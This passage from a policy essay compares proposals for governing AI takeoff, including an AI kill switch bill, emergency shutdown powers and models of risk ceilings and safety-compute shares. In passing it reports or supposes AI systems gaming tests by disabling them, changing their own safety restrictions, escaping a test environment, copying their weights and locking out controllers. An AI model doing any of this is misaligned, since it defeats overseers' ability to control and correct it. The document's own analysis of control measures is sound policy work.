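- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

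Only the second requires serious harm. The last could cover ordinary misbehaviour, such as a coding agent that turns off a test it was told to pass. The bill therefore requires something to have gone wrong already, but it could be minor. The proportionality requirement would be the main protection against an excessive order.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last a long time.

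The bill might not have covered either of the main incidents in the summer of 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began during a test. A government lawyer could argue that it still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It is also aimed at systems that companies offer to others, and the test used an unreleased model.

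With Fable 5, the alleged danger was misuse, which the bill clearly covers only after it has caused very large losses. The bill also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, the newest models, whose dangers people understand least, would be exempt until at least the January after their release. A court might read the phrase more broadly, and the Secretary could change the definition by rule.

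In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended and was due to join the House's Democratic leadership in January.

### Two broader proposals

The draft SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would weaken its emergency powers, because a government might need to stop a model at any time after the law passed. The House bill's 90-day deadline is much better in this respect.

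The Center for AI Policy's model bill, published in April 2024, went much further. As Zvi Mowshowitz describes it, the bill would have let the president declare an emergency for up to a year because of a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could have extended it. During the emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, restricted access to hardware, or stopped all frontier AI development. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the proposal "abjectly unconstitutional".

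| | Commerce order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Center for AI Policy bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | No published standard | That a covered incident has occurred | A national security risk from AI |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consultation | The president |
| What they can stop | Foreign nationals' access to two models | One company's model, fully or partly | Any frontier AI work, including all of it |
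| How long the order lasts | Until the department withdraws it | No stated limit | Up to a year, unless Congress extends it |

The differences in scope matter most for recursive self-improvement. The House bill focuses on models that are running and the people who use them, and does not clearly let the Secretary stop a training run or a company's research with an unreleased model. The Center for AI Policy's bill could have been used to stop both. The House bill could be acceptable to someone worried about a faulty product, but anyone who thinks the main danger will arise inside a laboratory would need something closer to the Center's bill.

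The House bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company earning $50 billion a year from a model, or about $137 million a day, could pay the fine and still profit from continuing, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order. The 2024 bill would instead have made ignoring an emergency order a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

### Copies that an order cannot reach

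A company can shut down a model only on computers it controls. The House bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it would probably not cover a company that only published a model's weights. If a company did both, an order could close its service, but every downloaded copy would still work. Export controls have a similar gap because they exempt software that is already widely available.

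The 2024 bill's hardware limits could have made a large open model harder to run, but they would have done little about a small one that runs on a home computer. The bill acknowledged that an open model might be impossible to remove from the market if it later proved dangerous. Mowshowitz concludes that developers should not be allowed to release the weights of models above the bill's "high-concern" threshold.

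A model that copies itself causes the same problem, because once it has sent its weights to a computer elsewhere, a shutdown order would stop only the original. The House bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. This is a sensible trigger, since it may be the last moment at which a shutdown would be enough.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A software switch might fail against such a system, so someone would have to cut the power at the data centre. An attacker who gained control of the switch could also turn off AI that hospitals or power companies depended on.

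Even a justified shutdown would do more damage as more organisations come to rely on AI. Under the House bill, the Homeland Security Department would be asked to consider this damage. One suggestion in the bill is to move critical operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A company could prepare for that by keeping its previous model ready to run.

### Should officials have this power?

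*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that concern about catastrophic AI risk could lead state and federal officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any real emergency happens. Public opinion could encourage this. A September poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

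The Fable order supports Frazier's concern. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but it would be hard to show otherwise without a published standard. The R Street Institute asks whether the government can now shut down an AI company's product whenever someone reports a vulnerability, even though all software has vulnerabilities.

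The House bill would leave a similar choice with political appointees. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that the Trump administration would decide when to shut down a model. DHS would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the intelligence director, but neither could block an order, and both serve the same president.

Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers too, but argues that a president facing an imminent catastrophe will stop the model whether or not a law allows it. Leaving the power undefined would therefore only remove its limits. Discussing the Fable order, Just Security argues that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may have only private, one-off directives to use. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

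This is a good argument for defining the power, but a new law alone would not stop officials from improvising. The administration had only just chosen a voluntary testing framework when it turned to export controls, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The House bill would leave export-control law unchanged, so an official who found the new procedure too demanding could still send another letter. To prevent that, Congress would also have to require the government to use the new procedure to stop a model.

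### Acting on harm or on a forecast

Even a carefully limited power is useless if the order comes too late. Suppose a group of AI agents running in a company's data centre has taken control of 100 outside computers when the company notices. Officials need two days to consult and issue an order, and the company needs half a day to comply. The table shows how many computers the agents would control by the time a stop takes effect, depending on how quickly the number doubles. It compares the House bill's 15-day reporting limit with a three-day limit and with an automatic stop that works within an hour.

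| The number doubles every | Report after 15 days | Report after 3 days | Automatic stop within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | About 570 | About 170 | About 100 |
| 24 hours | About 19 million | About 4,500 | About 103 |
| 12 hours | More than exist in the world | About 200,000 | About 106 |

A responsible company would probably stop the agents itself long before the 15 days ended, and officials might hear about the attack from its victims. But the government needs emergency powers most when a company is slow, careless or unwilling to act. A shorter reporting deadline would be an easy improvement, since a company can report an incident before it knows the cause.

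Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, predicts that self-improving AI could shorten the time between innovations from months to seconds. Goldstein gives no calculation, and the need for chips and experiments makes the prediction doubtful. If it were even roughly right, an official's order to stop a model would come too late, and only automatic limits or a rule already in force would help.

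Officials could gain time by acting on forecasts, but they would also stop many harmless models. Suppose they receive 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are about real dangers. If they correctly identify 90 percent of the real dangers and wrongly act on 5 percent of the other warnings, they will issue 9 justified orders and about 50 unjustified ones. If 100 of the warnings are real, they will issue 90 justified orders and 45 unjustified ones. People who disagree about how common dangerous models are will therefore disagree about whether a forecasting method is good enough. An administration that wants to punish a company could also cite a frightening forecast as its reason, which is harder to disprove than a claim that ten people have died.

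A legislature could deal with part of this problem by requiring stronger evidence for longer orders. An automatic system might pause a model for an hour when the model tries to read its own weights, because a false alarm would do little harm. An official might need evidence of a credible and imminent danger to extend the pause for a few days, and a judge's approval to extend it for months. The House bill asks the department to consider having companies prepare graduated responses to a credible risk, but it allows emergency orders only after an incident has occurred. Letting officials impose a short pause on evidence of risk would allow them to act before an incident. They would still need a safe way to end the pause, because a dangerous model will usually remain just as dangerous until its developer fixes the problem.

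## How each proposal fares if its assumption about speed is wrong

The eight proposals in this table rest on different assumptions about takeoff. "Stated" marks assumptions that the authors or sponsors make openly, and "inferred" marks those the design needs to work.

| Proposal | Takeoff speed assumed | Warning expected | When it acts | If takeoff is slower | If takeoff is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
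| Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience | Decades (stated) | Harms appear gradually as people adopt AI (stated) | Mostly during use | Little is wasted | Hospitals and utilities are still unprepared |
| Winter and Bullock's preparation | Unknown (stated) | Enough time to write rules once the danger is clear (inferred) | Now for expertise, later for restrictions | Some of the spending is unnecessary | Officials understand the danger but cannot stop it |
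| FRONTIER Act, July version | Slow enough for audits and new rules (inferred) | Audits find the danger in time (inferred) | During development and use | Companies pay for audits that find little | New rules arrive after the harm |
| Amodei's mandatory tests | Fast (stated) | Tests reveal the danger before release (inferred) | Before public release | Harmless models reach users late | The danger arises inside the company first |
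| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Self-accelerating (stated) | Current models already misbehave (stated) | Between training a model and using it for research | The burden is small | The wait adds too little time |
| AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares | About 18 months, as an example (stated) | Regular measurements of capability (stated) | Throughout development | Research slows long before it is dangerous | Officials adjust the shares too late |
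| AI Kill Switch Act | Slow enough for officials to respond (inferred) | A visible incident (inferred) | After the incident | Officials have years in which to misuse the power | The order comes too late |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Unpredictable (stated) | None that governments can rely on (stated) | Before training | People lose benefits for years with little gain in safety | It works only if it is already in force |

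In a slower world, most of these mistakes cost money and delay useful products, and a government can repeal the rule. In a faster world, some of the losses may be permanent. But unnecessary rules can also do lasting damage. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. As an example of the opposite mistake, they cite the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off or fall. The industry instead grew by about 25 percent a year, a rate that compounds to more than ninefold in ten years.

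Winter and Bullock say most of their measures will be redundant if AI progress levels off. If AI is about to transform society and serious dangers are already appearing, they accept that preparation may not be enough and governments may need to impose real restrictions.

### A speed limit that adapts

Economists have begun to study which rules work well when the regulator is uncertain. In Gans's model, society learns about harm only by using a technology, while in Acemoglu and Lensman's it learns as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two.

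In this model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm learns more by scaling up and by waiting, and it may know more than the regulator. It may also be more willing than society to take risks, because it keeps a large share of the gains or escapes some of the harm.

An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's scale in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm can expand up to the cap without paying a tax.

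Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the firm might know and want. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can beat direct control by the regulator, so no policy can guarantee more than direct control achieves. A better-informed firm may choose to stay below the cap, but because it is at least as willing to take risks as society is, its caution doesn't make society worse off.

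They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have good reason to replace later. This matters because a company may ignore a limit if it expects the government to back down.

The result protects a regulator that misjudges the firm, but not one that misjudges takeoff. The regulator still needs a starting estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and a correct understanding of how its own evidence will arrive. In the model, the firm controls the technology's scale exactly, which rules out a training run that produces a much stronger system than anyone intended. The model also has no foreign rival, and the paper gives no numbers for AI.

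### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes most of its numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The AI Futures Project offered both figures only as an illustration and said it was highly uncertain about them.

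In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months. Each month that a model is in use adds danger, and so does each step to a stronger model. Safety research reduces all later danger by some proportion. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

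The regulator wants to keep two promises. The first is a risk ceiling: the hazard, or the rate at which catastrophe threatens at any moment, must stay below 4.9 percent a month. The second is a deadline: no level of ability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise take the lead. Whether any rule can keep both promises depends on a short calculation:

1. Without safety research, the hazard from using the final model would be 282 percent a month, about 57 times the ceiling. A rate can exceed 100 percent, and this one means that catastrophe would take about 11 days on average.
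2. Reducing the hazard 57-fold means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. If the laboratory spent all its compute on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take about 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short.

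So no rule can keep both promises below 57 percent. Above 57 percent, a rule might still fail because the laboratory also needs compute to build stronger models. Gan finds a policy that works at 69 percent or more. Under this policy, the laboratory stops capability research for a year and uses all its compute for safety, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, it needs only 12.5 percent for capability research instead of 50 percent, and it uses the rest for safety.

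If safety research is 69 percent as productive as assumed, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, but customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work also leaves a risk of about 8 percent, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of that value.

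Gan repeated the calculation with a 25, 10 and 5 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, and the 57 and 69 percent figures did not change. But Gan also lowered the ceiling in proportion to the danger, to about 1 percent a month in the 25 percent case. The assumed danger matters a great deal if the ceiling is fixed. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and the original ceiling of 4.9 percent, the final model's hazard would be only about 12 times too high. Reducing it to the ceiling would take about 10.5 months of safety research, and some rule might work even if safety research were only 35 percent as productive as assumed.

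The length of takeoff affects how much service customers lose more than it affects whether the promises can be kept. With a 36-month takeoff, the two thresholds fall only to 50 and 59 percent, but under the policy that puts all spare compute into safety, customers lose 43 percent of their services over five years because they receive nothing for four years. If takeoff lasted nine months and the final model were just as dangerous, the deadline would leave only 21 months, and safety research would have to be at least 82 percent as productive as assumed.

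### Rules that depend on good safety research

Gan also compares six rules under different assumptions about safety research. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Five of the rules delay progress by up to a year, while the sixth, a minimum safety share funded by customers, causes no delay.

| Rule | Safety research works as assumed | It is a quarter as productive | It improves as total compute grows |
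|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Minimum safety share, funded by customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |

The risk ceiling is the best rule in one column and the worst in another. It slows the laboratory mainly towards the end, when its models are already dangerous. If safety research is weak, the laboratory spends many more months with those models, so the total risk can be higher even if the risk in each month is lower. Rules that move compute into safety research early are more dependable.

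This is a reason for caution about risk limits, which the AI Futures Project considers the best eventual design. But Gan tests only one way of obeying the ceiling, and a company might do better by starting its safety work sooner. The comparison also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed in every column. If weaker safety research makes full speed more dangerous, as seems natural, the ceiling can look better. With safety research half as productive as assumed, the ceiling then lowers the risk by 5.4 percentage points instead of raising it by 6.6, although it delays progress by almost 33 months.

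*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Suppose customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during takeoff. Taking compute from them, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if AI is less dangerous. Slowing capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

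The better source of compute depends little on takeoff speed and much more on how the company already uses its compute. Gan finds that taking some from capability research is better if that research uses more than about 64 percent. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That favours slowing capability research, though the figure includes free users and some safety work.

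Gan then considers a regulator that has to fix the shares before it knows how well safety research works. The regulator chooses the shares with the smallest regret, meaning the extra chance of catastrophe compared with a fully informed regulator's choice. In ten versions of the model, regret never exceeds 0.28 percentage points, but it rises to between about 5 and 8 points if safety research also makes AI more capable. A regulator can therefore set minimum shares without knowing how productive safety research is, but it needs to know whether work that companies describe as safety research also speeds up AI progress.

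### Act early or wait?

The choice between acting early and waiting depends on the chance of a fast takeoff. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an early law would do society 10 units of harm through delayed products and paperwork if takeoff is slow, but would prevent 90 units of harm if takeoff is fast.

| Policy | Cost in a slow takeoff | Cost in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 0 |
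| Wait | 0 | 90 |

If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) units from acting early and 90p from waiting. The two are equal when p is 10 percent, and above that acting early is better. At 20 percent, Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, the expected loss is 8 units from acting early and 18 from waiting.

People who agree on the probability of a fast takeoff can still disagree about the costs. If an early law delayed important medicines and cost 60 units, acting early would be better only if a fast takeoff was at least 40 percent likely. If the law cost 10 units but prevented only half the harm, the threshold would be about 18 percent. Applying a law to fewer companies lowers the threshold. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would apply preemptive rules only to the most sophisticated AI systems, which five to ten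 American firms make. If that halved the cost of an unnecessary law to 5 units, acting early would be worthwhile from about 5 percent.

### Light duties now, stricter ones later

A legislature can also combine the two policies by requiring companies to start reporting their progress now and setting a trigger for stricter duties. Suppose this monitoring imposes a loss of 2 units at either speed. In a fast takeoff, the trigger either prevents the harm or fails, in which case the full 90-unit loss occurs.

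| Chance that the trigger works | Probabilities of a fast takeoff at which the trigger is the best policy |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 3 to 29 percent |
| 50 percent | 4 to 15 percent |
| 20 percent | None |

A fairly reliable trigger is the best choice for people with quite different forecasts, but one that works less than about 22 percent of the time is never the best choice. False alarms also reduce a trigger's value. If a trigger that works 80 percent of the time had a one-in-five chance of imposing the strict duties unnecessarily in a slow takeoff, the range of forecasts for which it is the best choice would narrow to a 5 to 23 percent chance of a fast takeoff.

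Some proposals already contain parts of this design. Bullock (2026) argues that building government expertise fits well with other approaches to AI governance. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publicly report how far they have automated their AI research, which could supply the evidence for a trigger. Under OpenAI's blueprint, better monitoring would help governments judge later whether further safeguards are necessary.

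The AI Futures Project would start with the strictest measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, because it is simple and needs little preparation. Minimum compute shares for safety research or limits on research models would then replace the pause, and a risk limit might follow. The group would skip the pause if catastrophic abilities seemed far enough away. Companies would first devote about 5 percent of their compute to published safety research, a share small enough to be acceptable even if they used all of it to improve capabilities. The government would raise the share to around 25 percent once the research was producing safety progress without much capability progress.

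Representative Liccardo proposes a standard that rises with industry practice. CAISI would identify the best safety practices for each kind of risk, and a model that met them would be protected from state-law liability for that risk. Such a standard could keep up with new safety methods without a new law. In a fast takeoff, however, even the industry's best methods might not be good enough.

Without a trigger, legislators have to start again when their views change. Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, a September 2026 statement, said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The lawmakers who issued it had led the work on three state AI laws. Those laws mainly require disclosure, so the lawmakers could only urge companies to slow down.

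A trigger in American law would also leave foreign developers free to continue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes addressing this by combining domestic approval rules with an international agreement. Under the agreement, countries without certified rules for frontier AI could not import advanced chips.

### Disputed and missed triggers

Companies will have a strong reason to dispute that AI progress has reached a trigger, and the evidence may support several answers, as it did when METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic.

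Waiting for clearer evidence can leave regulators little time to act, because progress may be fastest at the end. The next table uses the equations in Gan's model to show how much time remains once AI has covered part of the distance from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts.

| Share of the distance covered when the trigger is met | Months left in an 18-month takeoff | Months left in a 36-month takeoff |
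|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 25 percent | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| 50 percent | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 75 percent | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A trigger at the halfway point leaves less than three months, about half the time the FRONTIER Act would allow for writing its main rules. Doubling the length of takeoff adds only about five weeks after the trigger, because most of the extra time comes before it. A slow start to takeoff is therefore weak evidence that a late trigger will be safe.

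A response that comes too late could do harm. In Gan's 18-month scenario, moving research compute into safety during a pause no longer reduces the total danger if the pause starts after month 16.7. By then, the existing model is so dangerous that keeping it in use adds more danger than the extra safety research prevents. This result assumes that the laboratory keeps running the model during the pause and that the danger ends when takeoff does. If the danger would continue after takeoff, a late pause could still be worthwhile.

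Government capacity can also fall short when it is most needed. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposed pre-release evaluations would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Suppose CAISI can evaluate 12 models a year. It could test them all if developers released 10, but if faster progress raised that number to 30, 18 would reach the public without a completed test, because developers may release a model once the evaluation deadline passes.

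Using several triggers reduces the chance of missing the danger. If officials have a 60 percent chance of noticing each of two independent signs, they have an 84 percent chance of noticing at least one. But if each sign has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 19 percent. A second sign also helps less if both rely on the same company's data, because they would tend to fail together.

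A legislature could instead make the stricter duties start on a fixed date unless an agency finds that AI progress has not accelerated. The duties would then apply even if the evidence were disputed, so companies would have a reason to share their data. In a slow takeoff, however, an understaffed or overcautious agency might let unnecessary duties begin. The legislature could limit this problem by making the duties expire after a short period unless the agency examines new evidence and renews them.
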